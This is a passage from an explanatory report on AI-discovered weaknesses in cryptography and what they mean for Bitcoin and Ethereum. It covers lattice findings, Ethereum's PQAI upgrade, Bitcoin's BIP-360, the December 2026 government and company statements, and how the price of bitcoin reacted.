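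The second set of findings, from November, concerns the structured lattices behind NIST's finished standards. Anthropic shared it with several outside cryptographers on 16 November, and two weeks later they published an assessment as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. Cryptographers had believed that the work needed to solve these problems grows exponentially with n, a measure of the size of each patterned block in the lattice. With the new algorithm, the work grows like n raised to a multiple of log n, which increases much more slowly than an exponential when n is very large.

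The standards don't use very large n. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) gives values of 256, 512 and 1,024. At those sizes the new algorithm is far slower than previously known attacks. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to attack even the smallest versions of ML-DSA and ML-KEM. According to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), the attack would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Ryan advises organisations that use the standardised schemes to do nothing for now.

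Larger versions of ML-DSA also keep n at 256 and add more blocks, so the speedup doesn't apply to them in the way the headline suggests. FN-DSA does increase n, from 512 to 1,024, so its security margins may need a closer look, although Ryan says the results don't break it either.

Anthropic's negative results are the most useful part of the November work for the dispute over AI. It reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the repeating pattern. Some of its results strengthened the theory behind lattices without that pattern. Outsiders had no such report about elliptic curves when Lindell and Drake disagreed in October. CIRG asks the AI companies to regularly report such results, including what they tried, which systems held up and how much effort they spent on each.

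The results still partly support Buterin's worry. Both the HAWK attack and the November algorithm exploit structure that makes lattice schemes efficient, and CIRG expects people to improve the November algorithm soon. CIRG also mentions separate, slightly faster attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers, which build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to EconoTimes, Drake thinks earlier publication could have changed which schemes survived NIST's selection. He may be right, since NIST chose structured lattices largely for their efficiency and might have weighed efficiency differently.

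But doubts about lattices are a poor reason to stay with ECDSA. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far less effort. It also encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. On a blockchain, such a combination works only if the network requires both signatures, because if it accepts either one, a thief needs to break only the weaker scheme.

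### Why Ethereum can do without lattices

Two computers need to agree on a secret key before they can encrypt a web page, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this with hash functions alone. Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* notes that lattices can replace elliptic curves in many of their uses, though not always as efficiently. The web therefore depends on ML-KEM, which is lattice-based. Payments on Bitcoin and Ethereum are public and need signatures rather than encryption, so both networks can avoid lattices if they accept longer signatures.

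The choice of hash function matters too. Ethereum Foundation researchers compared five and on 24 November recommended Keccak-256, which Ethereum already uses for addresses. They wanted "the largest public body of cryptanalysis", meaning published attempts to break the function, according to *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026). They turned down the faster BLAKE3 because fewer people had tried to break it and because its designers had cut its rounds, the repeated scrambling steps, to seven. Keccak has 24 rounds, and the best collision attacks published before 2026 reached about six of them.

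The rounds also give users early warning, because researchers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds and people can see the safety margin shrink before the full function is in danger. Hamilton asked for that kind of visible progress in attacking ECDSA. A shortcut could still break all 24 rounds at once, but hash function designers work hard to rule that out.

Another of the five candidates, Poseidon, would have been a riskier choice. Its designers built it from simple algebra so that proofs about it would take little computation, but that algebra also gives mathematicians more structure to use in attacks. Anthropic reported that Claude had found limited improvements, less than tenfold, in attacks on Poseidon. Hash functions that few people have examined can have serious flaws. In 2017, Heilman and several colleagues found practical collisions in one such function, Curl, which the cryptocurrency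 project IOTA had designed for itself.

Proofs such as STARKs need more than a good hash function. To keep them short, some designers had relied on a conjecture about error-correcting codes, and researchers disproved its strongest form in November 2025. Designers can instead rely on weaker statements that mathematicians have proved, but this makes the proofs longer. An upgrade based on hashes removes most of the risk from AI-found mathematics, but its designers have to check each remaining assumption.

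The development group Ethlabs argued in November that quantum defences would address only part of the danger from AI, because software flaws are a separate problem, according to EconoTimes' *Ethlabs Urges Ethereum to Make Quantum and AI Security a 2027 Priority* (2026). Claude had found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries before it found a weakness in HAWK. Post-quantum code is newer and less tested than the ECDSA code it would replace, so even if no mathematical attack ever came, a hurried upgrade could introduce a bug that loses coins.

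### Bitcoin's BIP-360

BIP-360, a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal by Hunter Beast, Heilman and Isabel Foxen Duke, would add a type of address called Pay-to-Merkle-Root. Like a Taproot address, it would let the owner set several alternative conditions for spending the coins. But a Taproot address also displays a public key, and anyone with the matching private key can spend the coins directly. A Pay-to-Merkle-Root address would omit that key and contain only a hash of the conditions.

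Older address types already hide the public key for simple payments, which helps against both quantum computers and AI. BIP-360 extends this protection to the more complex arrangements Taproot allows, and gives developers a place to add post-quantum signatures later. It would also remove the main weakness in Corallo's plan for backup keys inside Taproot addresses.

BIP-360 doesn't itself add a post-quantum signature. Owners would still sign with an elliptic-curve key and reveal it when they spend, so the new address would protect coins only until then, like any other fresh address. The proposal also adds no protection for coins that stay at old addresses, including Nakamoto's.

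The proposal entered the official collection in February 2026 as a draft for discussion, which committed nobody to adopting it. A second proposal would have to choose the new signatures, and Bitcoin's users would have to agree on both. Strategy, the company that holds the most bitcoin, promised the same month to start a security programme to coordinate work on the quantum threat. Money can pay for research and testing, but the people who run Bitcoin's nodes would still have to agree to the changes.

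### Ethereum's PQAI upgrade

Ethereum's plan is much broader. The Foundation calls it PQAI, for "post-quantum" and "AI", and made it the top development priority on 23 November. According to EconoTimes, it would replace elliptic curves in three places:

- Users would sign transactions with signatures based on Keccak instead of ECDSA.
- Validators would give up BLS signatures for hash-based ones, and a system named leanVM would compress them into short proofs.
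- Hash-based checks would replace KZG commitments, the short fingerprints with which the network verifies large batches of data.

The validators are the hardest part. Roughly a million vote every six and a half minutes, or about 30,000 in each twelve-second slot. Thousands of BLS signatures can merge into one 96-byte signature, but hash-based signatures don't merge. At about 3,000 bytes each, 30,000 of them would total 90 megabytes every twelve seconds, too much for people who run validators at home.

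Compressing the signatures takes a lot of computing. Danga reports that leanVM can prove more than 500,000 Keccak operations a second on the researchers' target hardware. If checking one signature takes about 200 operations, a single machine could handle about 2,500 signatures a second and would need the whole slot to handle 30,000. Several machines would have to share the work to finish in time for the next block.

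Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), an AI-written summary of the Foundation's announcement, reports that developers consider the project more complex than the Merge, the 2022 upgrade that replaced Ethereum's miners with validators. The Foundation has doubled its protocol security team, and other planned features will have to wait. Wallets, staking services and many smart contracts will also need new code. Drake has promised that each implementation will be formally verified, meaning that a computer will check a proof that the program meets its specification. That would reduce the danger from bugs, provided the specification is right.

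### Would the upgrades arrive in time?

At Devcon in Mumbai on 3 November, Drake hoped Ethereum would complete a full post-quantum and post-AI transition by December 2028, while the Ethereum Foundation was aiming for quantum resistance by December 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s 2029 Quantum Target Is Separate From Drake’s Broader 2028 Hope* (2026). Ethlabs then called for making the defence of validators and accounts the main priority for 2027. On 23 November the Foundation's internal deadline was still 2029, with a review due in January.

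About a week later Drake said that the Foundation had moved its target to mid-2028 and might go faster. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026) reports this alongside his new estimate of 2027 to 2028 as the window for attacks by ordinary computers. He gave no probability for such an attack. He also said the Foundation had a team studying attacks on elliptic curves with non-public AI models, which might give it some warning.

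Even the mid-2028 target falls late in that window. If a break were certain to come in those two years and equally likely on any day, it would have a 75% chance of coming before the upgrade was due. By a December 2028 deadline, nearly the whole window would have passed. This calculation overstates the danger because a break may never come, but it also assumes that Ethereum finishes on time. Ethereum's developers were planning the switch to validators before the network launched in 2015, but didn't complete it until 2022. They are more experienced now, and this time they have a strong reason to hurry.

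EconoTimes reports that developers are aiming to include the new signatures in the upgrade known for now as I*, but could move them into the one before it, Hegota. Owners would then still have to switch their accounts over, and many would put it off.

Drake also thinks networks might get some notice. He estimates that unreleased AI models are about nine months ahead of those anyone can download, so a company could announce that a break was possible, keep the method secret, and give networks about nine months before others found it. That would be enough time for an exchange to move its coins but, by the Foundation's own schedule, too little for PQAI unless most of the work was already done. The estimate also holds only if no one else finds the method independently.

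Bitcoin has no comparable date. Heilman estimated early in 2026 that a full move to post-quantum signatures would take about seven years, which would mean finishing around 2033. No foundation can set a deadline, and a change that many node operators reject can split the currency in two. SegWit, a change to the way Bitcoin stores signatures, was proposed in December 2015 and came into use in August 2017, and the dispute over it led some users to leave and create Bitcoin Cash.

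There are good reasons for this caution. Bitcoin's holders value it partly because its rules are hard to change, and a faulty signature scheme could cause permanent losses. Developers would also be choosing a scheme that has to last for decades while the evidence about lattices changes from month to month. Waiting might spare them a bad choice, but it also delays the migration.

Moving the coins takes time even after everyone agrees. Researchers at the University of Kent calculated in 2024 that transferring every holding to quantum-safe addresses would fill all of Bitcoin's blocks for about 76 days. If the transfers used only a quarter of each block, so that ordinary payments could continue, they would take about ten months.

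Companies that control their own systems can move much faster. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026), which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, moved its deadline for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI. It can update its servers and keep supporting older browsers while their users upgrade, whereas Bitcoin would eventually have to stop accepting the old signatures.

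## Did the December 2026 warnings prove the critics wrong?

The day before Cloudflare moved its deadline, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Drake had posted his warning eight weeks earlier. The news made his worry look much less eccentric, but neither the government nor the companies said anyone could recover a private key on the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use.

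### The statements of 2 December

The "Joint Statement on Recent Advances in Cryptographic and Cybersecurity Capabilities" came from the NSA, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and CISA, the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency. The version on the NSA website calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. The agencies wrote that American SI companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting those companies, they judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

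Because the sentence says "immediate and widespread", it would fit an attack that already worked against one rarely used system, or an attack on almost everything that was still a few years away. In a separate press release that day, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA said the discoveries and quantum computing together presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both descriptions can be true if the danger is serious but has not yet arrived.

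The NSA also published technical guidance for the owners and suppliers of national security systems, which handle classified and military information. According to *Prince* (Constantin, 2026), the agency told them to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which would include Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the NSA doesn't say in the guidance that the listed methods are broken or weakened, and that none of them is approved by the government for these systems. A list of unapproved methods would include Bitcoin's curve even if the curve were sound.

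Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government that night. Their full statement, published in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), is two sentences long. The companies "strongly support" the government's call to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards "as soon as possible", and they say they are helping others to do so. They mention neither AI nor any weakness. The statement is good evidence that eight large companies, several of them competitors, want a faster migration, but it doesn't show that all eight know what the AI companies found.

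Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare." British officials also confirmed that an undisclosed discovery affected cryptography in use and, like the Americans, saw no immediate threat. The urgency was new, since an order President Trump signed in June had given US agencies until 2035 to finish their migration, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

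### What Anthropic and OpenAI said

Anthropic (2026) published a further statement with OpenAI on 5 December. The companies said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. The companies also said the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices.

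That last assurance corrected a common assumption that the government's warning concerned the same discovery as Anthropic's lattice results, released only a day or so earlier. If it had, the advice to adopt NIST's lattice standards would have made little sense.

Both companies are also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and the most critical systems will move sooner. This is stronger evidence for outsiders than the assurances are, because a hurried migration is expensive and takes a lot of engineers' time. But a company has a reason to hurry that a Bitcoin holder doesn't. A spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once an attack exists, so messages that must stay secret for ten years are already at risk from an attack that is nine years away. Signatures don't have this problem, because a thief who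 learns a private key in 2035 can take only the coins still at the address then.

The companies said they were withholding their methods and exact discovery dates, and had restricted access to the findings. There is a strong case for this, since publishing a working attack before anyone can defend against it would help thieves most. It does mean that outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses are. As of 8 December, nobody had officially disclosed:

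- which algorithms the weaknesses affect, and whether Bitcoin's curve is among them
- how much computing an attack would need, and on what hardware
- whether anyone has recovered a full-sized private key with one
- when each company made its discovery
- whether another laboratory or government has found the same thing.

On 7 December The New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the weakness involved elliptic curves. According to Stone, one source told the newspaper that only a weaker version of this cryptography appeared to be exposed, and the reporters couldn't establish how severe the problem was. If that source is right, Bitcoin's curve may be unaffected. But nobody has explained publicly what "weaker" means here, so holders can't rely on that.

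On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation gave a more specific warning that the BN254 curve, which privacy apps such as Tornado Cash use, was vulnerable to attacks from today's computers (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Drake wrote the advisory with his colleague Antonio Sanso (채, 2026, *이더리움재단 “BN254 안전하지 않다”…L1은 무사한데 토네이도 캐시 이용자엔 인출 권고*). They said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe.

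BN254 is a poor guide to the strength of Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1. Its designers gave it extra mathematical structure so programs could check short proofs quickly, and that structure gives attackers options they don't have against secp256k1. In 2016, published research lowered BN254's estimated security from 128 bits to about 100. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't mention BN254. Still, the advisory shows that Drake was willing to say which systems he considered safe, which someone trying to spread panic would be unlikely to do.

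### Was Drake right about secrecy?

In October, Drake had inferred from how little cryptography OpenAI released that the government was keeping results out of sight.

The companies have now confirmed part of what he suspected. They told the government about their findings before telling the public, and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". Soghoian (2026) goes further in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, citing a Reuters report that the NSA had already made the laboratories stop their AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for future work. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to disagree with such restrictions. In their statement, they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

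Drake's inference was still poor when he made it. Stone dates the findings to October and November, and without exact dates outsiders can't tell whether there was anything to suppress when OpenAI released its papers on 6 October. Reporting a flaw privately before announcing it is also normal practice in computer security. It becomes suppression only if the announcement never comes, or comes too late for people to protect themselves.

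The secrecy creates a problem for the critics too. Lindell and Hamilton had asked for evidence, which is normally the right thing to do. But if the people who have seen the evidence can't talk, the critics won't get an answer whether the danger is large or small. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and he wants NIST, which sets civilian standards, to replace the NSA as the government's public voice. He criticises NIST's own statement, issued on 3 December, a day after the NSA's, for what it left out. Briefing independent experts would help bitcoin holders a great deal, even if the experts said only whether secp256k1 was affected.

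### Matthew Prince's advice to assume the worst

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said more than the government had. "Do not ignore this," he wrote on X, adding that Cloudflare had received a briefing and calling the matter "a big deal". When someone asked what was at risk, he replied: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography."

Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures use an elliptic curve, so traders and reporters took Prince's warning as news about cryptocurrency. The warning deserves some weight, since Prince had heard things that the October critics presumably had not. But he was telling engineers what to assume, not what somebody had broken. A sensible engineer who doesn't know which of ten systems is weak will plan to replace all ten.

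Prince's advice was also broader than the NSA's. The agency still accepts 3,072-bit RSA and the elliptic curve P-384 as temporary measures, and allows 2,048-bit RSA in older systems. If it knew of a practical attack on everything in Prince's reply, this guidance would be reckless for computers that hold military secrets. Shostack (2026) says in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince later walked back his remarks and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Shostack finds those guidelines unclear as well, which may be why so many people preferred Prince's version.

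Filippo Valsorda's reading was narrower than Prince's, because he suspected the common 256-bit curves in particular, but in one way more worrying, because he inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers. He reasoned that a new quantum method would be a significant threat only if somebody had also made great progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA had announced no such progress. This is a good argument, though he called his post "hastily drafted" and the NSA has not confirmed his conclusion. He also noticed that the agency hadn't changed its advice on lattices, which fits what Anthropic and OpenAI said three days later.

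Oren Falkowitz, a former Cloudflare executive who worked at the NSA for 15 years, thinks it hardly matters whether the threat comes from AI or quantum computers. "It's all just math," he says in *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red* (Roberts, 2026). That may be true for a company that has already decided to replace everything, but the difference matters a lot for Bitcoin, because a mathematical attack could arrive without the warning that progress in quantum hardware gives.

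### Coinbase's Code Red

Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive and Lindell's boss, published a staff memo on 3 December. He declared a "Code Red" to speed up the company's work on "post-quantum protections" and reassured customers about their assets. Five days earlier, Coinbase had written that there was no credible evidence that AI advances directly threatened its customers' crypto.

The two positions can be reconciled. According to Roberts, Armstrong pointed to the company's years of preparation and said he had called the Code Red because further AI discoveries could bring the danger forward. He did not claim that AI had already broken Bitcoin's signatures.

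In October, Drake had told the industry to brace for a possibility and start planning calmly, and Lindell had called this fear mongering. In December, Lindell's employer gave the possibility of further discoveries as its reason for an emergency programme. Armstrong had much better grounds than Drake, because the government had by then confirmed that relevant discoveries existed. But he was still acting before anyone had shown that his customers' keys were in danger, which is the kind of precaution Drake had recommended.

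Lindell responded to the December news in a post on X, which Roberts describes as widely shared. The crypto executives who objected to Prince's remarks had a fair complaint, because he alarmed bitcoin owners without telling them whether Bitcoin was affected. They would have had a weaker complaint against the NSA, which told its audience what to inventory and what to use instead.

### Zhao, Qureshi and Belshe

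Zhao changed his emphasis more than his prediction. In October he said that AI wouldn't break Bitcoin's cryptography and that phishing was the greater danger. In December he called for deadlines for upgrading the cryptography. These views are compatible, since it can make sense to prepare for a break one doesn't expect. But his call for deadlines suggests that he no longer thought the industry could put off dealing with the mathematical risk.

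Nobody can impose a deadline on Bitcoin's users, but Binance can set one for itself. In May, 85% of its bitcoin had exposed keys, and Zhao's call would have been more convincing if Binance had set a date for reducing that share.

Qureshi changed his position the most, though he had less to change than the others because in October he had objected mainly to Drake's remedy. The Times report roughly matched the view he had given three days earlier, that elliptic curves were probably weaker but perhaps not fatally so. The December news makes his own remedy, a backup signature, look more useful, and it gives owners a reason for registering one that they can explain to their colleagues.

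Nobody has so far shown a break in Bitcoin's cryptography, so Belshe's claim that AI will not break it still stands. But his claim covered all future AI, and he made it shortly before two AI companies reported weaknesses that nobody else had published. His joke that Anthropic was mainly good at advertising is now harder to defend, because OpenAI reported weaknesses of its own and the NSA would not change how it protects military networks to help a company's marketing. AI companies do, however, gain from a reputation for frightening abilities.

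### What a fall in the price can show

Bitcoin traded at about $82,700 on 8 October, the day Lindell and Belshe answered Drake. It was close to $60,000 just before the December statements and afterwards fell nearly 15% to a two-year low of just below $51,000.

| Date | Price of one bitcoin | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | about $82,700 | |
| Late October | about $81,000 | −2% |
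| Just before the statements of 2 December | about $60,000 | −26% |
| Low point after the statements | about $51,000 | −15% |

The timing suggests that the warnings caused most of the last drop in bitcoin's price, which cut the total value of all bitcoin by about $180 billion. Traders were already nervous because reports a few days earlier had said that the government considered existing plans against quantum attacks inadequate. Some were also alarmed when four wallets that had been inactive for about 17 years moved 200 bitcoin within hours of the warning, although the coins went to a safer type of address.

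The larger fall came in November and is much harder to explain. It came just after the Binance theft, and the price of bitcoin often moves by a quarter for reasons nobody can identify afterwards, so attributing the whole drop from $82,700 to fear of AI is a guess.

The 15% fall doesn't show how much traders raised their estimate of the chance of a break, because other things changed too. Some traders had borrowed money and had to sell when the price dropped, while others may have expected a bitter dispute over how to upgrade Bitcoin. Many probably sold because they expected everyone else to sell. If nothing else had changed, the fall would imply an increase of about 15 percentage points if traders thought a break would make bitcoin worthless, or about 30 points if they expected it to halve the price.

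Even a perfect measure of traders' beliefs would be weak evidence about the curve, because almost no traders had seen the findings and almost all had read the same vague statements as everyone else. Their record here is also poor. The price barely moved in the two weeks or so after Drake's warning, which would have counted in Lindell's favour if prices could settle such questions. It then fell sharply in December, although the strength of Bitcoin's curve had not changed since October; Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed".

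### "No break exists"

The public record still supports the critics on this point. Roberts found no evidence that anyone had cracked Bitcoin's cryptography, and no laboratory or agency has said that the elliptic curve Bitcoin uses is affected. Even a historic discovery about elliptic curves could fall far short of a break in Drake's sense.

The official assurances offer limited comfort, because "not an immediate threat" could be true either because the attack is too slow to matter or because it is practical but known only to people who will not use it. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which. If the attack is too slow, holders are safe until somebody improves the method. If it is already practical, they are safe only until somebody else finds it, and two companies working separately have already found weaknesses within a few months of each other.

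The first explanation seems more likely for Bitcoin's curve. If the companies could already empty large wallets, they would probably have set a deadline earlier than mid-2027 for moving their own systems. But organisations often move slowly even when they are frightened, so it is safer to say that nobody has shown a break than that no break exists.

### "No evidence of weakening"

This was Lindell's main claim, and it no longer holds for elliptic curves in general. The Ethereum Foundation has declared one deployed curve insecure against ordinary computers, and the Times has reported that the AI companies' findings involve elliptic curves. Both are evidence, though not proof, that secp256k1 is weaker than people thought in October. A discovery about one kind of curve makes a discovery about a related kind somewhat more likely.

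Lindell's claim fairly described the published research as it stood on 8 October. He was less justified in saying there was "no logical basis whatsoever" for inferring a danger to elliptic curves from AI's success in mathematics. In December the three US agencies made almost the same inference. They noted that AI models had solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, and wrote that this had "real implications for the digital security systems" people rely on. The agencies had much more evidence than Drake, because they knew about actual discoveries and he presumably did not. But Lindell had objected to the reasoning itself as well as to the lack of evidence, and the reasoning turned out to be useful.

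Hamilton had set a clearer test when he asked to see "meaningful progress on math related to ECDSA". The December reports come close to meeting it. They would meet it if the undisclosed weakness reduced the work needed to attack an ordinary curve of Bitcoin's size, even by too little to help a thief. If the weakness affects only special curves such as BN254, he could reasonably say that the test has not been met.

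### "No need to hurry"

None of the four critics said exactly this. Belshe wanted quick protection from quantum computers, and Qureshi was already designing a backup. But many people took "FUD" as permission to do nothing, and Zhao's advice to worry about phishing first had a similar effect. Of the three claims, this one held up worst in December, because the US government, eight of the world's largest technology companies and Coinbase all decided their existing timetables were too slow.

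The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for deciding when to start a migration. If the years that data must stay secret plus the years the migration will take exceed the time until somebody can break the old system, it is already too late to protect everything. For example, a hospital that must keep records private for 20 years and needs five years to change its systems is already too late to protect them all if a break comes within 25 years.

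For signatures the first number is zero, which gives Bitcoin more time than the hospital. But the second number is large. Heilman estimates that a full move to post-quantum signatures would take seven years, so Bitcoin would be late if a break came before about 2033. A threat can therefore require developers to start now even when it is far from immediate. This is true even if we consider only quantum computers, and AI is a second way the break could come early.

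Jacob Hoffman-Andrews and Erica Portnoy of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the news "a big deal, but not the end of the world". In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (2026), they want an urgent push from industry but tell ordinary users only to keep their software up to date. Stone similarly writes that ordinary bitcoin holders have nothing to move today and that fake "migration" offers are the bigger risk.

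The critics' fear of a panic still looks well founded, but their confidence does not. Companies that hold other people's coins can't use that fear to justify waiting, though, because they have the staff to move the coins safely.
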